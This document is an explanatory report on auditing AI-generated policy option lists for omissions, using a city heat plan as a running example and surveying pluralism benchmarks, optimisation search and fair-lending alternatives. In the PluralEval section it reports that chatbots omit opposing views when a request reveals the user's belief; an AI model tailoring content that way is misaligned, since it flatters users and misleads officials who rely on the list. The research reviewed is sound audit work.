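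The table gives the average share of viewpoints covered, adjusted for differences between questions. The weighted score counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political | Values and everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 41.7% | 53.0% | 21.9% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 40.4% | 44.0% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
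| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.7% | 51.9% | 28.9% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.7% | 49.2% | 26.8% | 44.2% |
| o4-mini | 39.3% | 48.6% | 35.8% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.7% | 44.2% | 22.6% | 44.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38.4% | 48.4% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 42.9% | 28.2% | 36.7% |

Most of the differences in the first column could be due to chance, and only Gemma was clearly below average. The ranking also depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the others, while DeepSeek V3 did the opposite. These models are from late 2024 and early 2025, so the scores themselves are out of date.

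Choosing the best answer for each viewpoint from all eight models raised coverage to 68.7 per cent. If the eight models had each covered 39 per cent independently, together they would have covered about 98 per cent (1 − 0.61⁸). The other models also missed much of what any one model missed. Some of this overlap may come from participants who would have given almost any answer a low rating.

### What a low score means

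On gun control, the program found six viewpoints. About 61 per cent of participants wanted stricter laws and another 5 per cent held a mixed position. o4-mini's answer covered those two viewpoints, for a score of 33 per cent, or 66 per cent when each viewpoint is weighted by the share of participants who held it. The other seven models covered none of the six.

The seven answers about gun control probably mentioned stricter laws but described each position only briefly, so people felt that the answers only partly represented their own views. OvertonBench therefore sets a higher standard than an option audit needs. A supporter of stricter laws may want the case for them made properly, but a single line on the menu is enough for an official to investigate the landlord rule.

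The number of viewpoints can also be misleading. On gay conversion therapy, the program found 13 viewpoints, but judging by the published shares, two of them accounted for 50 of the 61 participants and the other 11 had one person each. Three models covered only the two large groups and scored 15 per cent, although those groups made up 82 per cent of the participants. A group of one may reflect a rare opinion or careless clicking. An auditor who uses this method should check how many participants each missing viewpoint represents before interpreting the unweighted score.

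### Neutral answers and automatic judges

Seven of the eight models also had ratings from Model Slant, in which people compared pairs of answers for political bias. On the 15 shared questions, the models rated more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving one centrist answer that leaves out minority positions, while an answer that presents several positions may seem biased.

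The explanation is plausible, but seven models are too few to establish the pattern. A standard 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so there may be no relationship. Still, the result gives an auditor no reason to treat a neutral tone as a sign of completeness. A neutrally worded menu of heat policies could easily leave out duties on landlords and employers.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried to replace the human raters with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model received each participant's written view and their ratings of seven of the eight answers, and it predicted the eighth rating. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 when the average of the person's other seven ratings was used as the prediction, so the language model added little.

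The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores from people and from the judge. However, that figure comes from replacing the human ratings of one model at a time while keeping them for the other seven. Ranking all eight predicted scores against all eight human scores gives a correlation of about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The paper's scores for three later models, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, come from this judge alone, so they are weak evidence about what those models leave out.

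### Opinions from ordinary discussions

Auditors can also build a reference set from discussions people held for their own reasons. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) used about 1,200 Reddit threads in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. Some threads were about economics or politics, and in others people described a personal conflict and asked whether they had behaved badly.

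The PluralEval method splits each comment into single claims, groups the claims that express the same opinion, and summarises each group. A language model then checks which of these opinions a chatbot's answer contains. The splitting step would also be useful for policy options, because a resident's letter about a hot flat may propose a temperature limit, shutters and a helpline in one paragraph.

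The main finding is that the models covered fewer of the crowd's opinions when the request revealed what the user already believed, and tended to leave out opposing views. They also became worse at judging what other people think. In one check on personal conflicts, Mundada and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which of two opinions had received more votes. It was right 77.4 per cent of the time after a neutral request and 71.2 per cent after one that stated a belief.

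Suppose the mayor asks for heat measures and adds that landlords already face too many rules. The system might then leave out the landlord rule, even though it offers that rule to other people. The mayor may be content with that, but the council that later receives the menu won't know how the question was worded. An auditor should ask for the full request and run two more versions of it, one without the opinion and one with the opposite opinion. If the landlord rule appears only in those versions, the mayor's wording explains the omission better than a general tendency of the system does.

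The scores depend on a lenient matching rule. Two people checked 100 of the language model's decisions and agreed with 80 per cent of them. In most of the disagreements, the model had matched opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. If half of the 100 decisions were matches, up to 40 per cent of the matches could have been wrong. Mundada and colleagues reply that the same leniency applies to every chatbot, so comparisons between them still hold. That is reasonable if chatbots write in similar ways, though a long, vague answer probably gains more from lenient matching than a short, precise one. The reply also doesn't apply to an audit of a single system, which doesn't compare chatbots.

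A reviewer of the paper also objected that one experiment counts the opinions covered across several answers to the same question, whereas a user normally sees one answer. Pooling answers is the right way to test whether a system ever offers an option. To find out what a typical official misses, the auditor should score each answer separately and average the results.

Rare opinions seem to be left out most often, as were the more unusual uses for a rope. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) examined reviews written by models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, using high temperatures and personas to make the reviews more varied. Some models came close to the full range of aspects that human reviewers discuss, but the rarer aspects still appeared too seldom.

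### Chatbots on environmental problems

A 2025 study in *Environmental Research Letters* comes closer to policy options. Hamish van der Ven, who studies sustainable business at the University of British Columbia, and colleagues examined four chatbots' answers about nine environmental issues. The chatbots were ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2, all released in 2022 and 2023 and long since replaced.

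According to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, the chatbots consistently proposed incremental measures instead of radical change. Their answers emphasised government action and played down the role of businesses and investors. They also gave little attention to social justice and largely left out Indigenous and local knowledge.

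Unlike matching options one by one, this kind of analysis can reveal that a whole type of measure is scarce without anyone having to compile a complete list of measures. In the invented heat menu, for example, all seven options that match the reference set are services, public works or information that a city can provide itself. None of them requires a private company to act, but at least three of the 13 missing options do: the temperature limit for landlords, the ban on disconnections and the compulsory rest breaks. An auditor could sort every option by who would have to act, then compare the proportions in the menu with those in the rival sets.

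A lean towards incremental measures is hard to interpret without a human baseline, because civil servants asked about the same nine issues might also suggest mostly modest changes. The chatbots would then be reflecting normal government practice. That would still matter to someone who consults a chatbot hoping for ideas beyond the usual proposals.

The size of the effect depends on who relies on the answers. Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* quotes van der Ven as saying that how widely policymakers use these systems is a big question. In *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven argues that advertising could add a commercial motive for omissions, because an oil company might one day sponsor a chatbot's account of climate change and its solutions. An auditor could test for this by comparing the options listed by versions of a system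 with and without advertising.

Chatbots can also leave out an option by treating a disputed fact as settled. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, and none reliably acknowledged the disputes. These claims were not about policy. But if lawyers disagree about whether a city may regulate rented flats, and a chatbot assumes that it may not, its list of options will omit both the landlord rule and the disagreement.

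### Why a missing option differs from a missing view

A viewpoint belongs in a reference set because people hold it, but an option only has to be feasible and relevant, even if nobody supports it yet. For example, the landlord rule could save lives even if nobody in the city has heard of it.

This makes surveys a much better source of viewpoints than of options. If one person in a hundred would suggest the landlord rule, there is about a 55 per cent chance (0.99⁶⁰) that nobody in a sample of 60 would suggest it. Missing a view that 1 per cent of people hold may be acceptable in a study of public opinion, but missing an option that rare could leave a heat plan without its best measure.

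Weighting by popularity causes a similar problem. It makes sense for opinions, because leaving out the majority's view misinforms the reader more than leaving out a very rare one. But weighting options this way would give the landlord rule almost no weight whenever few people had thought of it.

Grouping people by their votes doesn't work for options either. It finds groups of people who agree with one another, but options usually aren't rivals, since a city can both plant street trees and paint roofs white. People who like one probably like the other, so they would end up in one group, and the auditor would count one viewpoint instead of two measures. PluralEval splits comments into single claims and matches the claims, which is a better model for an audit.

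Opinions and options also need different judges. Someone who holds a view can judge well whether an answer represents it, but supporting an option doesn't qualify someone to judge whether it is feasible, so options need a separate feasibility check.

A user's stated belief probably also affects which options a chatbot lists, because a system that avoids contradicting the user is likely to leave out unwelcome measures as well as unwelcome arguments. But the percentages for viewpoints, such as the score of 39 per cent, are not estimates of the share of good heat measures a chatbot would list.

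### The auditor's own agenda

Whoever makes the reference set decides what counts as an omission. They can therefore raise or lower the coverage of the same menu without writing anything false. The menu for the heat plan contains seven of the 20 reference options, which is 35 per cent. An auditor who sympathises with tenants might split the landlord rule into five rules for different kinds of housing, which would lower coverage to 29 per cent (7/24). An auditor who works for the system's developer might merge the four measures for safer homes into one, which would raise it to 41 per cent (7/17).

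The choice of questions also matters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues dropped political questions on which participants nearly all agreed or most were neutral, and those that people rated as very unimportant. That is sensible for a study of disagreement, but it would remove the issues that concerned Bachrach and Baratz, which never become controversial because somebody keeps them off the agenda. For the 45 questions on values, a language model also wrote the first statements for participants to vote on. Participants could still write down a view that the model had overlooked, but the earliest participants couldn't vote on it.

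A reviewer of PluralEval pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the site. OvertonBench represents the United States. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on how models handle differences in human preferences and found only four that met their criteria for studying the range of views on an issue. All four treated the population as a whole rather than examining coverage by country or social group, so there is little evidence on whose views models tend to leave out.

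A biased reference set does more damage if developers train on it. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for covering the perspectives in a reference set. Before this training, one model with 3 billion parameters averaged 27 out of 100 when explicitly asked for several perspectives. Afterward, it averaged 47 without being asked. The reference perspectives came from a machine-generated collection that people had reviewed, and Fu and colleagues used a language model to add more until every situation had at least five.

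People who review a machine's list can remove bad entries, but they may not notice what is missing. A model trained on the list could learn to reproduce its gaps and would still score well on a test drawn from the same list. The minimum of five also assumes that every situation has at least five perspectives, and in some situations the fifth may be added only to meet the minimum.

An auditor can limit these problems by testing a menu against reference sets from groups with opposed interests. A tenants' union and a landlords' association could each recruit sources and screen the options for the heat plan. They would probably disagree about the coverage score. But if both accept that a ban on disconnections is feasible and relevant, the finding that the menu left it out is hard to dismiss as a product of either group's agenda. If only the tenants' union accepts the landlord rule, the auditor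 should still report the gap, along with the association's reasons for rejecting the rule, so that the council can judge for itself.

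## Adversarial search for options a menu lacks

A tenants' union and a landlords' association can each draw up a reference set without seeing the AI system's menu. An auditor can also do the opposite: show someone the menu and ask for a good option that isn't on it. In this adversarial search, the searcher may be a person, a language model or an optimisation program. The task is to find an option x that will

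maximise d(x, M), the distance from x to the nearest option in the menu,

provided that x meets the city's constraints and v(x) ≥ (1 − ε) × v(best option in M).

Here v is an option's value and ε (epsilon) is the slack, meaning how far a missing option may fall short of the menu's best. In the heat example, the menu's best options were worth 4 points each, so with a slack of 5 per cent a missing option needs at least 3.8 points to qualify. The landlord rule, the ban on disconnections and the nurses' visits qualify, but the ten trivial options do not.

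Independent sources spend much of their effort on cooling centres and street trees, which the menu already has. A searcher who has seen the menu can skip these, and a single success proves that the menu has a gap. But the options found this way can't be used to estimate how many are still missing, because the searcher avoids the menu's options on purpose.

The auditor should report options found by adversarial search separately from the reference set. Adding them to the set would lower the menu's coverage, and a persistent searcher could keep lowering it by finding more.

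### Searching a mathematical model

Optimisation researchers have searched this way for decades, on problems where a program can calculate any plan's cost and check its feasibility. They call the method modelling to generate alternatives. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Brill, who wrote about public-sector planning in 1979 and developed the method with colleagues in 1982. DeCarolis applied it to energy policy in 2011. He and his colleagues later argued that energy models should offer several feasible alternatives, because a cost function can't fully represent social and political preferences. For example, a council may reject the cheapest plan for a reason the model leaves out, and then need another that costs about the same.

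The basic method has four steps:

1. Find the cheapest feasible plan and call its cost C.
2. Choose a slack, such as 5 per cent, and accept any feasible plan that costs at most 1.05 × C.
3. Among the acceptable plans, find the one with the greatest total distance from the plans found so far.
4. Add it to the list and repeat step 3 until nothing new turns up.

Suppose the city has to protect 1,000 vulnerable residents. Cooling centres cost $100 per person, nurses' visits $104 and shutters $110. The distance between two plans is the sum of the differences in how many people each measure serves.

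| Round | Cooling centres | Nurses' visits | Shutters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | $104,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 0 | 500 | $105,000 |

In round 2, every plan without cooling centres is equally far from the first plan, so the program picks the cheapest. In round 3, the total distance from the first two plans is 2,000 plus twice the number of people with shutters, so the program includes as many shutters as it can. Each one costs $10 more than a place in a cooling centre, so the $5,000 of slack covers 500. A fourth round returns the nurses' plan again, and the search ends.

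An ordinary optimiser would have reported only the cooling centres, although the city could replace them entirely for 4 per cent more. With a slack of only 2 per cent, round 2 could have moved just half the residents from cooling centres to nurses' visits. No amount of slack would have produced the landlord rule, because the model has no variable for it. The method can find overlooked combinations, but only of measures that somebody has already thought of.

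Schricker and colleagues used a more elaborate version to plan the energy supply of an industrial site in Germany from 2025 to 2045. They considered seven scenarios for the prices of electricity, natural gas, hydrogen and carbon certificates. For each scenario, they found the cheapest plan for someone who knew the prices in advance. They then measured other plans by their regret:

regret = (cost of the plan − lowest possible cost in that scenario) / lowest possible cost in that scenario.

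The seven plans that were each made for a single scenario had worst-case regrets of 6.1 to 30.9 per cent. A plan chosen to minimise worst-case regret kept it to 2.2 per cent by including connections to both the gas and hydrogen grids, so that the site could switch fuels. The other seven plans were based on different assumptions, but all of them left out this option because each was made as if future prices were certain.

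The researchers then looked for every plan that kept its regret within a set limit in all seven scenarios. They varied the capacity of 14 groups of technologies in up to five investment years, which gave 58 variables. With a limit of 3.5 per cent, the range of possible capacities was, on average, about 60 per cent as wide as with a limit of 10 per cent, so even a small limit allowed much of the available choice. But a large share of the range was surplus capacity, meaning extra equipment that the site would install and mostly not use. A plan can therefore differ greatly from the others simply because it adds something pointless.

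This kind of search can also put bounds on where missed plans could lie. Each run pushes as far as possible in one direction, returns an acceptable plan at the edge, and proves that no acceptable plan lies further out that way. The plans found so far enclose an inner region in which every plan is acceptable, and the proofs define an outer region that contains all acceptable plans. Any acceptable plan the search has missed must lie between the two. Schricker and colleagues compare the areas of these regions for every pair of variables and aim each new run at the largest remaining gap. Simpler versions have no such check. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) warns that methods that return only a few alternatives may omit important ones.

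The proofs depend on linear costs and constraints, which ensure that any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Policies described in words lack this structure, so nobody can prove, for example, that every good measure against heat lies between planting street trees and regulating landlords.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

In American law, lending and hiring cases can depend on a similar question, whether a firm overlooked a feasible option. Under disparate impact, a policy can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. The plaintiff first shows that the policy has unequal effects on, say, men and women. The firm may answer that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same need.

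When the policy is a predictive model, such options are probably common. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that they almost always exist, because many different models can be equally accurate, and that firms should have a duty to look for them.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, turned the search into an optimisation problem. Let f₀ be the lender's model and f an alternative. The task is to

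minimise disparity(f)

provided that FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) + ε and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀) + ε.

FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model rejects. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of future defaulters whom it approves. Disparity in these experiments was the difference in FNR between two groups. The program searches all linear models, which add up weighted facts about an applicant, and eliminates large batches at once. It can find a better model, which the researchers call discovery, or prove that no linear model meets the conditions, which they call refutation. A faster, approximate search couldn't prove this, because it might miss a model that meets them.

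They ran 18 audits, covering three datasets, two types of lender's model and three sets of market conditions. Every audit returned a model with less disparity, and the improvement persisted on new data in 15 of them. In 14 audits, the program also proved that no linear model could do better on the audit data. In one audit based on credit files, the rejection rates of reliable borrowers with short and long credit histories differed by 13.9 percentage points under the lender's model and by 3.3 under the alternative. Both error rates also fell slightly. The program ran out of time on that audit, so a better model may exist.

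Some of the 18 finds are doubtful. In the three German credit audits of a random forest, a more complex type of model, the alternative approved slightly more defaulters than the lender's model did. Gillis and colleagues say they could treat that case as a refutation. Even a refutation covers only linear models and one dataset, much as a failed search for subsidies can't rule out a useful regulation.

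Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that a searcher can satisfy a formal test with a worthless option. Suppose a court measures accuracy on a lender's old records and disparity on its recent applicants. A model that approved exactly the people in the old records who repaid, and every recent applicant, would have perfect accuracy and zero disparity, but no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must also judge whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on people it has not yet assessed.

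They also examine two excuses a firm might offer for not finding an alternative. One is that accuracy conflicts with equal treatment. If two groups repay at different rates, a perfectly accurate model must approve them at different rates, but this limit matters only for models far more accurate than most real ones. The other is that the search is too hard. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly, but a firm with full information about its applicants could quickly get as close to the best model as it liked.

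Even an honest search can discard the best option. Laufer and colleagues retrained a model 100 times with random variations and kept the version with the lowest disparity. This reduced disparity among new people by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points on income data, depending on the type of model and variation, but made no clear difference on the much smaller German credit dataset. The version they kept was the best of the 100 on new data in 30 to 73 per cent of searches using the income data, and in under 2 per cent using the German data. They therefore doubt that courts should punish firms for considering and rejecting a better model. Similarly, if an AI system's drafts show that it considered the landlord rule and dropped it, that alone is not evidence of bad faith.

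Firms differ in how much performance they will give up for a fairer model. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people in the field, reports that some firms build thousands of models and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1 or 2 per cent of the target. Search methods differed greatly between firms. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some lenders also accept an alternative that is less accurate than their current model if it still beats an earlier one. An auditor of menus should define "nearly as good" before the search begins, because otherwise anyone who dislikes an option it finds can say that the option falls just short.

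Lenders now have a weaker legal reason to search. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The removed test included the step about less discriminatory alternatives (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Bureau had never taken this position in the law's nearly 50 years, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026).

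Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading. The rule also doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state laws on disparate impact, as KPMG (2026) notes. Hiring claims fall under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the rule doesn't amend.

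### Asking a critic what is missing

When the options are written in words, a person or a language model has to search for the missing ones. A program can calculate a loan model's error rates, but it can't work out whether a city could enforce a temperature limit in rented flats. The simplest approach is to show a language model the menu and ask what is missing.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found more flaws than people who didn't. Later research suggests, however, that models are much better at finding mistakes than gaps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked them what was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in that test scored between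 86 and 99.5 per cent at detecting inserted text, and that scores for removed text were 57 per cent lower on average. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped a lot, but an auditor could only do that after finding the gaps.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested critics on lists, which are closer to menus. They took lists of words that fit a definition according to WordNet, a dictionary database, and either added two wrong words or deleted two right ones. They then asked a language model to correct each list.

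| Reviewing model | Planted wrong words caught | Planted omissions caught | Unsupported additions per intact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model found more of the deleted words mainly by suggesting many more words. Some of its additions to the intact lists may have been correct, because WordNet leaves out some synonyms.

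To rule out that problem, the researchers ran another test with exact rules, such as "contains a double letter". The reviewer, GPT-5.1, saw all 15 candidate words and only had to check which ones were missing from the answer. It caught 64 per cent of the omissions, but it proposed additions to 54 per cent of the lists that were already complete. The difference is 9 percentage points, with an interval from −1 to 20. When the error was a wrong word rather than a missing one, the difference was 30 points. Subtracting the two rates is a harsh correction, since naming the exact missing word takes more skill than adding any word at all. But the task was far easier than auditing a menu, because nobody can show a reviewer every possible heat measure.

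Newer models may do better. In a related test, GPT-5.1 had to write out such lists itself, and its F-score rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when it could reason before answering. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reasoning let it apply the rule to one word at a time. That only works for rules that can be applied mechanically, which excludes a criterion like "good heat measure".

Fox and colleagues found a partial remedy while studying AI-written notes of medical consultations. They removed a known fact from each of 298 notes, added or altered something in 202 others, and tested eight designs of AI judge. The judges scored the flawed note below the correct version 79 to 94 per cent of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when a fact had been removed. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Rewording the judges' instructions or taking several votes didn't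 produce a usable detector.

Splitting the task into two steps helped. The model first listed the facts established in the consultation, then checked the note for each one, so it had specific things to look for. One version of this method flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 per cent of the correct notes. Another flagged 36.9 and 6.2 per cent respectively. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions.

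A medical transcript contains every fact the judge has to check, but there is no comparable record to check a menu against. The auditor could instead use documents such as other cities' heat plans, housing statutes and old consultation responses. The critic would list every measure these documents mention and check each one against the menu. This adaptation is untested, and it can find only measures that somebody has written down.

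People may be better critics in their own field. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians who reviewed notes caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But physicians know what a complete note should contain, while few officials have a comparable template for a heat plan.

### Searching one region at a time

An auditor can also replace the question "what is missing?" with a systematic search of different kinds of option. Quality-diversity search, a method from research on evolutionary algorithms, keeps the best option found in each region of the space instead of only the best overall. A well-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It works as follows:

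1. Choose a few features of the options and use them to divide the space into cells.
2. Put the existing options into their cells.
3. Pick one of these options and change it.
4. Find the cell where the new option belongs. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it is better than the option already there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

For the heat plan, one feature could be who has to act: the city, landlords, employers or the electricity company. The other could be the means: paying for something, informing people or imposing a legal duty. Together they make 12 cells. The menu's seven matched options occupy only two, because in all seven the city either pays for something or informs people. Two small changes can lead to an option the menu lacks. The search might start from "send text warnings to residents", change who acts to get "ask landlords to warn their tenants", and then change the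 means to get "require landlords to keep flats below a set temperature".

The original methods needed a program to score every option. Bradley and colleagues, in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), had language models make the changes and judge the results, extending these methods to creative writing. Jaramillo, Squires and Togelius (2024) used quality-diversity search to study bias in models for managing staff. Nobody seems to have tried quality-diversity search on policy menus.

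The auditor's choice of features largely decides what the search can find. The ban on disconnections and a duty to offer payment plans both impose a legal duty on the electricity company, so they compete for one cell, and the search discards the ban if the judge prefers payment plans. Keeping several options per cell would reduce this problem. A cell may also be empty because there is no good option of that kind, so an empty cell isn't necessarily a gap.

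### Finds that aren't real gaps

Rewarding a searcher for distance from the menu encourages it to propose strange options. Laufer and colleagues' useless lending model passed a formal test, and much of the variety in the German energy plans was idle equipment. Every find must therefore meet a minimum standard of value, however strange it is. Demanding bolder ideas doesn't replace that requirement. It made GPT-4o's product ideas more alike, and a model's more unusual answers tended not to score higher for creativity. The finds should then go through the same blind screening as any rival set.

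Critics also report omissions that don't exist. A model that has to name a missing option will usually name one, as GPT-5.1 did for more than half of the complete lists. False alarms matter most when real omissions are rare. If 10 of 100 medical notes had an omission, the more sensitive of Fox and colleagues' two methods would correctly flag about four of them and wrongly flag about six others. Most menus probably do lack something, so the usual false alarm in an option audit is an option that is missing but isn't worth adding, or one that the menu already includes in other words. The auditor can require each proposal to state who would act, under what legal power and at what cost, and can let the critic answer that nothing is missing.

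The searcher may also share the audited system's blind spots. Chen and colleagues tested whether small models could repair their own lists by answering ten times, pooling the answers and checking each item. The pooled answers contained 43 to 55 per cent of the correct items, so even perfect checking would have left out about half. The repaired lists were no better overall than those from a single attempt. A critic built on the audited model would probably also miss options the model left out, so the auditor should choose critics as carefully as sources of rival sets.

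Critics that only delete can make a menu look better without improving its coverage. Each round of review raises the menu's validity by removing bad options but adds none of the missing ones. Chen and colleagues also examined 43,227 scored items from a working system whose answer keys had gone through adversarial review. Omissions in those keys outnumbered wrong inclusions by ten to one.

### When a search finds nothing

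As with rival sets, a search that finds no missing options doesn't prove that a menu is complete. Chen and colleagues point out that even a perfect judge of individual options would have to check every possible option to prove that.

How much a failure should reassure the auditor depends on the searcher's detection rate, the probability that it finds a gap when there is one. Suppose the auditor starts out 60 per cent sure that a menu lacks a good option. If the detection rate is 15 per cent and screening removes all false finds, then after a failed search

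chance of a gap = (0.6 × 0.85) / (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4) ≈ 56 per cent.

The search has barely changed the auditor's opinion. With a detection rate of 80 per cent, the chance of a gap would fall to about 23 per cent.

The auditor can estimate the detection rate by removing options from a list that contains many good ones, such as the 20 in the heat reference set. In each trial, the auditor removes one option, gives the searcher the rest as if they were the menu, and records whether it names the missing option. The auditor runs one trial for each of the 20 options and includes some intact lists to measure false alarms. If the searcher finds six of the 20, its estimated detection rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 12 to 54.

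Removing an option completely is difficult. Of 126 attempts by Fox and colleagues to remove a fact entirely from a medical note, 55 failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. An auditor who deletes the nurses' visits from a menu but leaves "support vulnerable residents" creates a similar problem, because a searcher could reasonably think the vague option includes the visits.

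The measured rate also depends on which options are removed. Street trees are easy to think of, so a searcher that detects their absence may still miss the landlord rule. The best options to remove are good ones that came from rival sets and that the audited system rarely lists. Somebody has still thought of these options, so the measured rate probably overstates the searcher's chance of finding those that nobody has thought of.

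Repeating the search helps less than the average detection rate suggests. If every missing option had a 30 per cent chance of being found in each search, five independent searches would miss only 17 per cent of them (0.7⁵). But if half the options had a 60 per cent chance and the other half had none, the average would still be 30 per cent, and five searches would miss about 51 per cent. The auditor should therefore run the planted tests several times and check whether the searcher keeps missing the same options.

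A long run of failures does put a limit on what more searching of the same kind will achieve. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, derived such a limit for firms that keep retraining a model in the hope of finding a fairer one. After t independent attempts, where t is at least 2, the chance that the next attempt beats the best so far is, with confidence 1 − α, at most

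1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and the limit is about 7 per cent after 100 attempts and 1 per cent after 1,000. These limits are looser than those from the 3/n rule for an option that never appears, but they hold even if the searcher uses the results to decide when to stop. For a menu, each attempt could be a new conversation in which a critic proposes one missing option and the screeners score it.

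The guarantee holds only if the attempts are independent and all follow the same procedure, so it doesn't cover a quality-diversity search, which builds each new option from earlier ones. Like an estimate of missing mass, it also applies only to the kind of searcher that made the attempts.

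## What an audit costs and when to stop

A language model can suggest hundreds of heat measures for a few dollars, but people still have to check which ones are new and whether any would work. Suppose an auditor compares a menu of 15 options with 300 rival options from a leading model, in 20 lists of 15. The table assumes that sorting and matching cost $40 an hour and specialists cost $100 an hour. These rates and the numbers of options left after each step are invented.

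| Step | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 20 lists from a model | $2.50 |
| Removing duplicates | sorting 300 options into 100 groups, 5 hours | $200 |
| Matching | 100 options against 15, 12.5 hours | $500 |
| Feasibility screening | 100 options, one specialist, 10 minutes each | $1,670 |
| Judging merit | 60 remaining options, four specialists, 10 minutes each | $4,000 |

The total is about $6,400, and generation accounts for less than a tenth of 1 per cent of it.

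### Generating the options

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If a request uses 500 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, including the model's reasoning, one list costs

500 × $0.000008 + 3,000 × $0.00004 ≈ $0.12,

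or less than a cent per option.

Prices are also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. A score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

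The rate also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold for another. Nobody seems to have measured how fast the cost of finding a given share of good policy options is falling. But even a 13-fold fall would save this auditor only $2.30 out of $6,400. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader similarly predicted that the cost of checking and approving a model's work would fall much more slowly than the cost of the work itself.

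Options from people cost far more. Terwiesch and colleagues cite a standard estimate that an idea generated in a company costs tens to hundreds of dollars, including meeting time, travel and overheads. At $50 each, 150 ideas would cost $7,500, more than all the other steps combined. Recruiting members of the public online should be cheaper, but they may know less about what a city can do.

### Matching by hand and by machine

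The auditor should remove duplicates before matching. Comparing all 300 rival options with a menu of 15 takes

300 × 15 = 4,500 comparisons,

or 37.5 hours at 30 seconds each, which is three times as long as for 100 distinct options. Removing the duplicates pair by pair would be even slower, because 300 options form 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, or about 374 hours of work. In practice, people sort options into piles, which takes a few hours but makes it easier to overlook a duplicate.

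An automatic filter can discard the pairs least likely to match, so people check only the rest. Suppose 120 of the 300 rival options each have one match in the menu and the other 180 have none. The table shows two hypothetical filters based on text embeddings.

| Filter | Pairs left to check | Hours | Real matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Loose (keeps 30% of pairs and 98% of matches) | 1,350 | 11.3 | about 2 |
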